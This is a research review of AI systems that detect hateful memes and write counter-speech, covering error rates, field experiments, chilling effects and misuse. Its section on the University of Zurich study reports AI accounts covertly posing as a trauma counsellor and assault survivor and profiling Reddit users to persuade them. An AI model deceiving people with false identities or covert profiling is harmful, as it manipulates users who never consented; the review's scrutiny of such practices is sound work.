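People also apply insults to themselves, as Simon Tam did when he named his band The Slants. A poster for one of the band's concerts combines an Asian American face with a slur, and a system without information about the band could easily misclassify it as an attack. Sun and colleagues' method begins with a check for obvious hate, which flagged 31 of the 361 posts whose picture and text were both harmless. Most of the 31 contained words that looked hateful but served a harmless purpose, such as making fun of oneself. The check only determines how closely the system examines a post afterward, so these were not final verdicts.

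The evidence on dialect is older and comes from written posts. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained programs on five collections of tweets. The programs classified tweets in African American English as abusive much more often than tweets in standard American English. Current models may have less of this bias, but the newer tests don't measure it, because they sort memes by rhetorical device, target or platform and not by the author's dialect.

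Political criticism is at risk for a different reason. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,455 real memes from X, Weibo and 4chan's politics board. One of its eight categories of hate is politics, which includes hate "stemming from government policy failures or partisan disputes". The most common explanation attached to a hateful meme in the dataset is that it expresses political hatred.

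Some of these memes may well attack a protected group too. But a furious meme about a minister's failed housing policy could also fit the category. If a model flagged that meme, the flag would count as correct rather than as a false positive, because the disputable judgment is in the label itself.

### What newer models get wrong

Results for models newer than GPT-4o are scarce, partly because commercial providers block the tests. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) excludes OpenAI's reasoning models because the company's servers refused more than 30% of the requests. *Learn Before You Judge* excludes OpenAI's models for a similar reason. An operator relying on such a service would need a rule for memes that the model refuses to process.

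The highest accuracy on Facebook's memes in these studies is 83.5%, from the detector in *Learn Before You Judge*. It is a small open model that first learns background knowledge about the memes, then learns to classify them, and finally practises on the cases it finds uncertain. The papers rarely print the share of harmless memes flagged, but their other scores are enough to calculate it approximately:

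| Model | Test memes | Harmless memes flagged | Hateful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with PEST | Facebook | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | Facebook | 15% | 34% |
| Detector in *Learn Before You Judge* | Facebook | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | Xing and colleagues | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 | Xing and colleagues | 4% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | Bhaskar and colleagues | 73% | 26% |

How often harmless memes are flagged depends at least as much on the test as on the model. GPT-5-mini flagged 15% of the harmless Facebook memes but 73% of Bhaskar and colleagues' harmless memes, which they designed to be difficult. It flagged the hateful memes in that set at nearly the same rate (74%), so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart.

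Xing and colleagues' test probably has the opposite bias. Three AI models proposed the labels, and the team discarded memes that remained ambiguous, which removed many of the cases a detector would get wrong. One of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was later evaluated on the same test and had the highest accuracy at separating hateful from normal memes, 90%, but that result is hardly independent because the model had helped label the memes. Even on this test, Gemini 3's rates in the table imply that only about 10% of its flags would be right if 1% of memes were hateful.

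A detector trained on one collection of memes may also do poorly on another. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Qwen-3 on the Facebook memes. It reached a macro-F1 of 74% on that collection but 46% on their own memes, about what guessing would achieve. They did not test the detector from *Learn Before You Judge*, but it was also trained on Facebook's training memes before it was tested on the Facebook collection.

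GPT-5 and Gemini 3 date from 2025, and developers have released stronger models since. The newer models may well understand satire and counter-speech better, but the results above don't measure by how much.

### Attempts to reduce the mistakes

Giving a model more context can make it flag more harmless memes. When Xing and colleagues added the text of the post in which each meme appeared, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 found more hate, but the share of harmless memes they flagged also rose, from about 6% to about 20% for GPT-4o and from about 4% to about 11% for Gemini 3. Context that would help a person may have given these two models more material to misread as hateful. Two of the open models, LLaVA-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, instead flagged fewer harmless memes with the post text but also found much less hate.

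Sun and colleagues use a simulated trial. One model acts as a prosecutor and looks for hidden hate, a second defends the post, and a third decides after reading their arguments. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 51% to 87% on the posts in which one part cancels the other.

The trial had a different effect on Facebook's memes. GPT-5-mini missed about 18% of the hateful ones instead of 34%, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. But the share of harmless memes it flagged nearly doubled, from about 15% to about 28%. Perhaps the prosecutor's presumption of guilt led GPT-5-mini to flag memes it would otherwise have passed. Sun and colleagues present the result as an improvement, which it is for detecting hate but not for people who post harmless jokes.

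Targeted training looks more promising. Bhaskar and colleagues trained steering vectors, similar to MemeSense's shift vectors, on 500 of their memes. Qwen-3's accuracy on harmless contrast and counter-speech rose from about 25% to 66%. But the training and test memes used the same 25 rhetorical devices, so the gain may be smaller on memes that use other devices. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers don't offer.

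The remaining mistakes are hard for a meme's author to fix, because removing a word often leaves the meme flagged. Bhaskar and colleagues took 50 harmless memes that one of the improved models had flagged and covered parts of each, one at a time. In 31 cases, the meme stayed flagged whichever part was covered.

A system could also stay silent unless the model is confident, but models can be confident and wrong. Mei and colleagues measured the uncertainty of their detector's decisions by entropy, which is 0 when the model gives one answer a probability of 100%. The average was 0.019 for correct decisions and 0.048 for wrong ones. They emphasise this difference, which is useful, but an answer given a probability of 99% would have an entropy of about 0.056, so the detector typically gave even its wrong answers a probability close to 100%.

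### Mistaken flags against missed hate

Reducing mistaken flags usually means missing more hateful memes. In PEST, the open model InternVL3 flagged about 10% of the harmless Facebook memes, less than half of GPT-4o's rate, but it missed about 47% of the hateful ones.

Missed hateful memes harm the people they target, who tend to take silence for agreement. The memes that systems miss include coded ones designed to escape notice. When Xing and colleagues tested Gemini 3 on memes from Weibo, a mainly Chinese-language platform, it flagged no harmless memes but found only 17% of the hateful ones. A cautious system might therefore protect people attacked in Chinese far less than people attacked in English. Readers who got used to seeing replies under hateful memes might also assume that the platform had approved any meme without a reply, though none of these studies tests this.

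Still, a mistaken public reply harms someone who posted a harmless meme, while a missed hateful meme leaves its target no worse off than before the system existed, as long as people keep answering hate themselves. At PEST's rates, if 1% of memes are hateful, the system would send about 28 mistaken replies for every correct one. To break even, the average correct reply would have to do about 28 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. If the system flagged only 1% of harmless memes, it would send close to one mistaken reply for every correct one.

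A private warning that the poster can dismiss does much less harm than a mistaken public reply, so more mistakes are acceptable, although people who receive baseless warnings will probably learn to ignore all of them. For public replies, avoiding mistaken flags should come first, even if the system then misses half of the hate, because bystanders can still answer the memes it misses. InternVL3's lower rate of mistaken flags is still far too high for public replies. If 1% of memes were hateful, it would send roughly 20 mistaken replies for every correct one.

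## Whether machine replies silence, persuade or provoke

Researchers have begun to test how people react when a machine rebukes them. These reactions matter because a correct reply is worth little unless it changes what somebody thinks or does, and a mistaken reply does the most harm if it makes someone give up a lawful meme.

### Why a reply seems harmless

Counter-speech researchers usually regard it as safe for free expression. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, reason that a reply removes no content and therefore doesn't infringe the poster's freedom of speech. Suppressing speech means stopping a speaker from speaking or an audience from listening. A reply under the bus meme does neither, because readers still see the meme and its author can answer back. Nobody has a right to publish without criticism, and the "more speech" remedy depends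 on critics being free to reply.

This argument is convincing when the reply comes from a stranger. A platform's own bot is different because the company that runs it can also suspend the author. Lawyers speak of a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech because they fear a penalty, even if no penalty would have followed. The author of a flagged meme may not know whether the flag counts against their account, so the cautious choice is to delete the meme and avoid the subject. A platform could reduce this fear by stating in each reply that no further consequences will follow, if that is true and people believe it.

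The argument fails for pre-posting warnings, because there is no post yet to stay up. If the author gives up, nobody else can point out that the machine misread the meme. Rieger and Haim defend friction, meaning design features that slow people down, because a pause reduces impulsive behaviour and gives people time to reflect. That is a good reason to interrupt someone about to post an insult in anger. But most jokes aren't worth much effort to the person posting them, so a warning may stop a harmless joke more easily than it stops a committed propagandist, who will click through it.

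A bot can also reply to everything a person posts for years. A hundred rebukes in nearly the same words are closer to harassment than to criticism. Obermaier and colleagues warn of "censorship by noise", Zeynep Tufekci's phrase for a flood of messages that drowns out genuine conversation even though nobody deletes anything. They also expect some people to react against replies that seem patronising. Persistent replies could therefore silence some authors and provoke others.

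These objections show that deletion by a platform isn't the only way to suppress speech. They don't show how often replies have this effect.

### Telling silencing from persuasion

A reply persuades people if it changes their view of the meme or of the group it attacks. It silences them if they keep their view but stop expressing it because that has become too costly. The trouble is that researchers mostly observe what people post, and the two can look the same from outside:

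| What happens | It is persuasion if | It is silencing if |
|---|---|---|
| The author deletes the meme | They now think it was unfair | They still think it was fine but fear a suspension |
| The author posts less | They have lost interest in attacking the group | They no longer dare to joke about the subject |
| The author abandons a meme after a private warning | They notice an insult they hadn't intended | They expect the platform to punish them |
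| Other people avoid the subject | They agree that such jokes are cruel | They have seen the author's public rebuke and don't want one |

One way to tell persuasion from silencing is to ask whether the person would have done the same if they had been certain that ignoring the reply would have no consequences. "Inspectors checked this line last year" can work on someone who has nothing to fear, while "Your colleagues can see this account" works mainly by frightening the person.

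Research on hate speech rarely distinguishes between silencing people and persuading them, because it counts any reduction in hate as a success. For instance, *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) investigates whether new members of online hate communities stop posting there after they encounter counter-speech. Few people would regret that outcome, but critics worry that an automated system could send the same replies to people whose memes are harmless and cause them to post less too.

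### Early experiments with prewritten replies

The first field experiments used prewritten replies rather than having language models write one for each post. Hangartner and colleagues (2021) answered racist posts on Twitter, and Obermaier and colleagues reprint some of the wording. One reply reminded the poster that people they cared about could see the post. Another politely asked the poster to stop tweeting and included a picture of two funny birds. Bär and colleagues, who based their own prewritten replies on earlier work of this kind, report that appeals to empathy significantly reduced racist hate on the platform.

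Bilewicz and colleagues (2021) ran a bot in two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. When it detected a personal attack, it replied with disapproval, an appeal to social norms, or a reminder to consider other people's feelings. According to Obermaier and colleagues, the share of verbal aggression fell. Both experiments measured what people posted afterwards, so they can't show whether those people changed their minds or merely became careful.

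Chung and colleagues found in their review that some studies reported less hate after counter-speech and others more. The results depended on the speaker, the target, the strategy and how researchers measured success.

### The field experiment on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel tested whether a language model could do better by tailoring each reply to the post. In June and July 2024 they searched X for hateful posts by keyword, checked the results by hand, and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to five groups. Each user in four of the groups received one public reply, and the fifth group received none. The replies either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, and were either prewritten or composed by Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. They came from accounts made to look like those of ordinary people, which had unisex English names, posted remarks about sunsets and shared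 material from NASA.

The team then followed 2,664 users for two weeks. It recorded whether they deleted the original post, used software to count the hateful posts among up to 100 of their recent ones, and measured how much the toxicity of their language changed:

| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | +3.4% |
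| Prewritten appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | +3.0% |
| AI appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | +9.7% |
| Prewritten warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | +1.9% |
| AI warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | +4.5% |

To compare the groups more fairly, Bär and colleagues fitted a regression for each outcome:

$$y_i=\alpha+\theta t_i+\beta^{T}x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The outcome for user $i$, such as the number of hateful posts, is $y_i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if the user received the reply under study and 0 otherwise. The list $x_i$ holds facts about the user from before the experiment, including follower count and earlier hateful posts. The constant is $\alpha$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The number of interest is $\theta$, the average difference the reply made.

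The prewritten warning was the only kind of reply that reliably reduced later hateful posts, by about one per user compared with no reply. Users who received the AI-written appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who received no reply. The prewritten appeal had nearly the same effect (2.6 points), though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The appeal to empathy seems to have discouraged deletion whether or not AI wrote it.

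Neither the AI warning nor the AI appeal to empathy significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity compared with no reply. But both did worse than their prewritten equivalents. Users who received an AI warning posted 0.84 more hateful posts than users who received a prewritten one, and the AI appeal to empathy led to 2.8 percentage points more toxicity than the prewritten appeal.

"Backfire" is a strong word for these results. If replies had no effect, about one of the main analysis's 18 comparisons would look significant by chance. Four did, but none would survive a strict correction for the number of tests. The difference between AI and prewritten warnings was also no longer statistically significant when the team allowed for different effects on paying subscribers. The safest reading is that tailoring the replies brought no benefit and may have done some harm.

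Later summaries overstate the findings of Bär and colleagues. Obermaier and colleagues write that replies that seemed inauthentic provoked backlash and entrenched hateful views. Bär and colleagues offered inauthenticity only as a possible explanation for their results, and they measured what users posted, not what they believed.

The most interesting result for free expression is that the reply that worked was a prewritten warning. Users who received one didn't delete their original post significantly more often, but they posted less hate afterwards. One example of a warning in the paper, "such posts can damage your personal and professional reputation", is about what may happen to the user and includes no argument about the group under attack. The drop in hateful posts is consistent with caution, but it could also come from a change of heart or from users posting less of everything.

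If automated replies work by deterrence, the best evidence that they reduce hate is also a reason to worry about them. A warning that makes a racist more careful about posting could have the same effect on a family that receives one by mistake for a wedding photograph. The experiment can't show whether this happens because everyone in it had posted something hateful. The researchers also checked every AI reply for tone and cultural sensitivity before sending it, so they tested a much safer system than one that finds its own targets and answers them unsupervised.

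### Bystanders who follow the bot, and bystanders who leave it to the bot

Replies also reach readers who have not posted anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such readers in *Echoes of Norms*, using a bot called Civilbot whose replies GPT-5 had written in advance. The 52 participants were mostly Chinese students, aged 18 to 27, who opposed hate speech but usually stayed out of arguments about it. Each participant read eight hateful posts on an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, each followed by one reply from the bot.

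The eight replies covered every combination of form (question or statement), tone (friendly or sharp) and appeal (to reason or emotion). The bot's username had the tag "platform", so participants knew it was an official account and not a person.

Participants found the counter-speech fairly credible, rating it 3.33 out of 5, but rated the strength of its reasons only 2.84. Replies that appealed to reason did better than emotional ones on quality and acceptance, with small to medium differences. Several participants disliked expressions of solidarity from software. One said that "I stand with X" means something from a real person, but that the robot was "just typing words".

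The bot only slightly increased participants' confidence and willingness to join in, and none of the three choices made a significant difference to either. Wang and colleagues base their claim that a friendly tone helped on the interviews and the pattern of average scores, since their own test found no reliable effect. The study also had no comparison group that read the posts without the bot, so answering the same questions twice may account for some of the change.

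According to the interviews, the average moved so little because replies affected people in opposite ways. A good reply encouraged some people to add their own arguments, while others felt they no longer needed to. Many were content to "like" the bot's comment, and two wished it could act as their spokesperson. After a poor reply, one participant lost confidence because the AI had more information about the subject than they did and still failed, while another wrote a comment because the bot had missed the point.

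If bystanders often leave the answering to a bot when its replies are good, automating counter-speech could reduce the number of people who practise it. This wouldn't silence anyone, since bystanders would still be free to reply. But many already stay quiet because they assume someone else will respond, and a bot that always replied would make that assumption correct.

Some participants' remarks are closer to the worry about official rebukes. One said that "people usually won't argue with a robot" and that most people would accept its judgement. Others thought that hateful posters were unlikely to argue with a chatbot, which they liked because it could stop a quarrel from growing. These are disadvantages for someone whose meme the system has misread, because the audience trusts the accusation and there is nobody to persuade that it is wrong.

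Participants noticed some overreach. One said that the bot's answer to a post expressing an opinion with little hostility "really felt like attacking someone". Another noticed that the bot had misunderstood a post. Even these volunteers, who disliked hate speech, sometimes sided with the person being rebuked.

### Whether more context makes a better reply

Replies that miss the point might improve if the model were given more context about the conversation. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested this with 128 toxic comments from American political communities on Reddit. They built 36 versions of a system based on Llama 2, an older open model, and had people rate replies from seven of them. Some versions were given up to two earlier messages in the conversation, some were given ten of the author's previous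 comments, and some had extra training on counter-speech or ordinary Reddit exchanges.

Two groups, of 2,444 and 2,353 people, rated the replies. The first group, which saw only the toxic comment and the reply, rated the version that used both the conversation and the author's history as more adequate than the basic version and more likely to persuade the author to behave civilly. In the second group, which also saw the context, only the version that used the conversation without the author's history scored significantly higher for persuading the author. Using someone's old comments, which is far more intrusive than using the conversation, may therefore add little.

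The "can be" in the title matters because the four versions with extra training did worse than the basic one on nearly everything. One of them received the same conversation and history as the best version, but 116 of its 128 replies showed no attempt to moderate the discussion, and 11 were toxic. Another produced 17 toxic replies. Cima and colleagues attribute the toxicity to the training on Reddit exchanges, about a fifth of which were toxic. A system can therefore provoke people by joining in the abuse.

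The raters never saw these toxic replies, because the team showed them only typical examples from each version. The automatic scores did not reflect the problem either, since they placed the version with 116 failures among the best. When raters saw the context, the versions they ranked higher tended to get lower automatic scores. This is another reason to distrust the similarity scores that developers of meme systems rely on.

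The raters guessed how a reply would affect someone else, and their ratings agreed poorly. Nobody sent the replies to the people who wrote the comments. When Bär and colleagues sent tailored replies to real users, they found no advantage, so a reply that looks persuasive to an onlooker may not persuade its recipient.

### What AI persuasion depends on

These modest results are surprising, given how persuasive AI can be in other settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again.

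Ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points more. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, an AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

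The advantage came mostly from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

An automated reply to a meme has almost none of the length or dialogue of the debate experiments. PEST's interventions are about 30 words long, shorter than the limited AI's messages, and they come one at a time. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to a conversation and typically spent 14 minutes on it, whereas someone who posts a meme hasn't asked for a reply and can scroll past it. But Obermaier and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hackenburg and others in which conversations moved opinions only about three points more than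 static messages did. A short reply could still influence a reader, but there is little reason to expect the effects that the debate experiments found.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A bot that replied to the same people repeatedly might sustain the effect or might annoy them. The researchers call for experiments on repeated conversations.

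Their findings on accuracy matter more for mistaken flags. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were wrong. If readers are as bad at judging accusations, a fluent explanation of why the wedding photograph mocks a religion may convince some of them, with only the photograph itself as evidence against it.

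Telling people that AI wrote a message may not make it less persuasive, but it may make them less willing to join a discussion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made policy messages no less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels. Rieger and Haim cite experiments by Wu and colleagues (2025) with 809 people, who were more willing to engage when they weren't told that AI had written the counter-speech.

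The same experiments found that empathetic messages drew more engagement than factual ones, while Civilbot's audience preferred replies that gave reasons. These findings are compatible, since wanting to join in is different from finding an argument strong. Obermaier and colleagues suggest that AI should supply facts and point out contradictions while people express empathy and solidarity. That division fits most of the evidence on persuasion. The experiment on X tested only empathy and warnings, so its disappointing results for AI don't show how hateful posters would respond to a short, accurate correction.

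### From text to memes

All of these experiments used written posts, comments or conversations. The closest any of them came to a meme was the picture of the two birds, which was used as a reply. Applying the results to memes therefore requires some guesswork, and several differences between memes and text suggest that memes would be harder to answer well.

Facts help only when a meme makes a claim. "Guess how many bought a ticket" implies that a religious minority dodges fares, so a reply can rebut it with figures from ticket inspections. "Parasites always ride free" is mostly an insult, which statistics can't correct. A machine would have to use empathy or warnings instead, the two approaches that gave weak or troubling results on X.

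Humour makes an earnest reply look foolish. Participants in the Civilbot study complained that the bot's formal language clashed with the casual style of the posts and sometimes made it sound ridiculous. Those posts were ordinary text, and the clash would probably be worse in reply to a joke. The meme's author can say that the bot has no sense of humour, and an audience that finds this funny may share the exchange more widely than the original meme.

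Deletion also means less for a meme than for a written post. People who post a meme often did not make the image, so they may delete it after a reply just to end the argument, without having been persuaded. Deleting one copy also leaves the others in circulation.

### The people these experiments leave out

The experiment on X followed people who had posted hate, Wang and colleagues interviewed people who had read it, and Cima and colleagues' raters judged replies to other people's toxic comments. None of the three studies measured whether people who post lawful, harmless things censor themselves after receiving an automated rebuke. Rieger and Haim describe a chilling effect caused by hate speech itself, so their evidence can't show what happens to people who receive a reply by mistake.

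The experiment on X studied only the kind of people who would deserve a reply. This is a serious gap because, at PEST's error rates and with few hateful memes on a platform, nearly all replies would go to people whose memes were harmless.

Researchers could hardly send false accusations to innocent people just to see whether they fell silent. A platform that already ran such a system could study the question more ethically by withholding a random half of its replies. Reviewers would later check all the flagged memes and pick out the harmless ones. The chilling effect would then be the difference between two averages:

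$$\text{chilling effect}=\bar{y}_{\text{withheld}}-\bar{y}_{\text{sent}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average number of lawful posts that the people who posted these harmless memes publish over the following months, calculated separately for those who received the reply and those whose reply the platform withheld. Researchers could anonymously survey both groups about which jokes or opinions they had decided not to post, and whether they had changed their minds or only become afraid. The experiment would cause no extra accusations, and half of the people the system had misjudged would be spared one.

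## How automated replies can be turned against people

An experiment that withholds half of a system's replies can help show whom the system harms, but only if the operator wants to know. Some operators won't care, and a few may want the system to harm people. Automated replies can hurt the wrong people in three ways: a well-meant system can make more mistakes about one group than another, an operator can stretch the definition of hate to cover critics or a minority, and outsiders can provoke or copy the system to harass someone.

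### Unequal mistakes

Older detectors flagged African American English more often than standard American English, and Gemini 3 missed most of the hateful memes from Weibo. Obermaier and colleagues trace part of this problem to how researchers build training data. Several people label each post, and researchers use the majority's label. If most annotators don't belong to the group concerned, they can outvote its members. The system then misses subtle insults that mainly members would recognise, and it may also learn to flag the group's own jokes.

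Small differences in error rates add up for people who post often. If a system flags a share $f$ of someone's harmless memes, and they post $n$ of them, the chance of at least one mistaken reply is

$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

A person who posts 100 memes a year has a 63% chance of receiving at least one mistaken reply if their group's error rate is 1%, and a 95% chance if it is 3%. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. In practice, a system that misreads someone's dialect will probably misread it every time, so fewer people receive a mistaken reply than the formula predicts, but some receive dozens.

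The people hate speech hurts most may also receive more than their share of automated replies. Rieger and Haim note that minorities, women, journalists and activists attract a disproportionate amount of online hate and are often the most likely to answer it. They may have to show a hateful meme to answer it, and detectors often mistake such posts for hate.

Even correctly flagging a meme can lead to unequal treatment, because a language model may reply differently to different people. Cima and colleagues warn that generated replies may repeat stereotypes or vary with a user's politics, culture or language. One person who posts the bus meme might get figures from ticket inspections, while another gets a warning about their job.

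An auditor could check whether the system treats groups differently by comparing flags and replies across them. But the auditor would have to know which group each author belongs to, and a platform that collects this information creates a new danger for the people it wants to protect. Asking volunteers to report their own group would be safer than using software to guess it.

### An operator who redefines hate

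Suppose someone posts a photograph of the transport minister on a crowded bus, with the caption "never bought a ticket in his life". Facebook's definition of hate doesn't cover this, because the meme attacks the minister for his conduct and not for a protected characteristic. But PEST and UnHateMeme take their definitions from a few sentences in a prompt, which the operator can rewrite. If the operator added "public officials" to the protected groups, the same software would generate rebukes to people who mocked the minister. MemeGuard would not need a new definition, because its prompt describes every meme as toxic.

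A government that wanted human moderators to do this would have to instruct them, and some might refuse or tell a journalist. Software would leave fewer people who could do either. The change would also be hard to see from outside, because the replies would still be polite and condemn hatred.

Detecting hateful memes may be more dangerous than replying to them. Obermaier and colleagues warn that authoritarian governments can use detection systems for "surveilling dissidents". A system that answers memes has to find them first, so it can produce a list of who posted what and when, which a government could keep even if it switched off the replies.

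Rieger and Haim point out that laws against opinions carry severe risks under "institutional bad faith", meaning that officials use a rule for purposes other than its stated one. Automated replies could be misused in a similar way, even though they ban nothing. A minister who can't prosecute people for a joke may still be able to have a state-run account rebuke each of them in public, which could frighten many of them into silence.

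Obermaier and colleagues want the law to give civil-society organisations a formal role in overseeing such tools, and want regulators to examine who makes each decision and why. This would help where courts can enforce it, but would do little in a country where the government controls both the courts and the organisations.

### Outsiders who provoke or copy the system

If user reports trigger the replies, a coordinated group of outsiders can aim them at one person by reporting everything that person posts. Obermaier and colleagues describe this risk for tools that help people report hate speech, which attackers could use against counter-speakers. The system's operator may be acting in good faith and see only that many people have complained.

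Copying the technology gives attackers more control. Software that can read a post and write a relevant reply can also write an insult tailored to that post. Obermaier and colleagues warn that people could use AI to mass-produce hate aimed at counter-speakers, including personalised memes, manipulated images and rapid floods of comments. These attacks could also discourage others from speaking up.

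Before generative AI, attackers used cruder methods to target people with abusive images. In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, Tim Wu (2018) quotes the journalist David French, who received doctored pictures of his daughter in a gas chamber after he criticised Donald Trump. The account doesn't suggest that software made or sent them automatically. Someone had to find a photograph of the child and edit it, which an image generator now makes much easier.

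Researchers also publish their tools. Cima and colleagues made all their models available for download, including the versions that wrote toxic replies. Publication lets other scientists check the work, but the team then can't control who uses the models or for what.

### What changes when software writes the replies

None of these abuses is new, but automation makes them cheaper. The students who wrote MemeGuard's human replies needed six to eight minutes per meme. At that speed, a campaign of one million replies would take 100,000 to 133,000 hours, or 50 to 67 people working full time for a year. A language model can draft the same number without human writers, although the operator still pays for computing and accounts to post from.

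A program can also keep replying to thousands of people at once, long after a volunteer who dislikes their memes would usually have lost interest. Its operator therefore doesn't have to decide who is important enough to pursue.

Automation may change personalization the most. A person would need much of an hour to read a stranger's old posts and work out what might move them. Cima and colleagues automated this. Some versions of their system received a person's earlier comments. Others received a profile written by a language model, which read 20 of the person's comments from anywhere on Reddit and summarised their writing style, favourite words and main interests.

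The team then measured how closely each reply matched the vocabulary and style of the person who wrote the toxic comment, using more than 130 grammatical features to compare style. It counted a closer match as better. The method works only on people who write a lot. The researchers dropped 164 of 292 otherwise eligible toxic comments because their authors had written fewer than 20 comments.

Cima and colleagues say they used only public comments and didn't infer sensitive characteristics. But a summary of someone's interests can reveal a religion or an illness even if no one asks for that information. If a system's data showed that a man had just lost his job, its reply could offer sympathy or warn him that future employers might see his meme. The researchers acknowledge that others could adapt their methods for "manipulative, deceptive, or politically targeted persuasion at scale".

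### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich had already used this kind of profiling on people without their knowledge. From November 2024 to March 2025, it ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

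The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the team randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a language model guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind imitated comments that had earned deltas before. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

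The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the imitations 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. These figures warrant some caution because the team replied to 1,061 posts but left out more than half, which had since disappeared. The human figure is also an average over everyone who replied, including people who made little effort, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts. The one-point difference between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the profiling had no clear benefit.

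According to the abstract, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful or unethical content, but the accounts still used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

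Reddit later let the community's moderators release 1,532 of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that the accounts claimed some identity or personal experience in 43% of them. They also classed 46% as "identity targeting", but that label covers even a comment that mentions teenagers in general, so the figure doesn't show how often the accounts used what they had guessed about a particular person.

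The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator. According to ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit*, the plan the university originally approved did not include personalization. The researchers replied that the study's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

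The experiment matters here because a small team built the whole process from models available in 2024. An operator who wanted to target critics would only have to choose different posts to answer. The experiment wasn't counter-speech against hate, though, and the people it deceived had at least asked for disagreement.

### Documented misuse

Other documented cases involve automated or AI-written comments, but none concerns a system that replies to memes. Wu describes how, in 2017, someone used bots to send the US Federal Communications Commission comments in the names of more than 100,000 real people, apparently all opposing its net neutrality rules. The bots drowned out other people's comments but didn't reply to anyone. Jaidka and Ahmed cite reports of covert political campaigns that used language models to write comments and invent personas, some of which attracted little attention.

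Wu also describes Russian "troll armies" that swarm journalists and other critics. These attacks are the closest precedent for turning replies against people, but the attackers were mostly human, and bots helped spread their messages. The lack of a case involving memes is weak evidence of safety, because none of the four systems described earlier has had a reported trial on a live platform.

Covert persuasion may also achieve less than the Reddit figures suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot's hidden arguments moved opinions about a tenth as much as one open conversation did. But a campaign against critics could still work without persuading them, by exhausting them or burying what they say.

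### Whether replies can censor by flooding

Brandeis's remedy of more speech assumes that people have time to listen to it. Wu argues that this was reasonable in the 1920s, when few people could publish and the main danger they faced was arrest by the government. Now almost anyone can publish, and listeners' attention is scarce. Someone who wants to suppress an opinion can therefore leave it online and bury it under other speech. Wu calls this flooding, or reverse censorship.

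The best evidence about a real flood of posts comes from China. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) studied leaked emails from one district's propaganda office. They extracted 43,757 posts that government workers had written while pretending to be ordinary citizens. None of the posts in a random sample of 200 argued with critics, although most observers had expected them to. About 80% of all the posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as praise for national heroes. The cheerleading came in bursts, often around protests or political meetings.

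King and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government fabricated social media posts to distract people, since changing the subject usually ends an argument better than a rebuttal does. They estimate that it fabricated 448 million posts in 2013, a rough figure scaled up from a single district. They couldn't measure how well the distraction worked. They found no sign of bots, so the operation shows what a state can do with human labour alone.

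A labelled bot that answers hateful memes differs from this operation in almost every respect. A single labelled reply is ordinary criticism. It stays on the subject, doesn't pretend to come from a crowd of citizens, and may draw attention to the meme. If King and colleagues are right about distraction, a government that wants people to forget the joke about its minister should avoid arguing with it.

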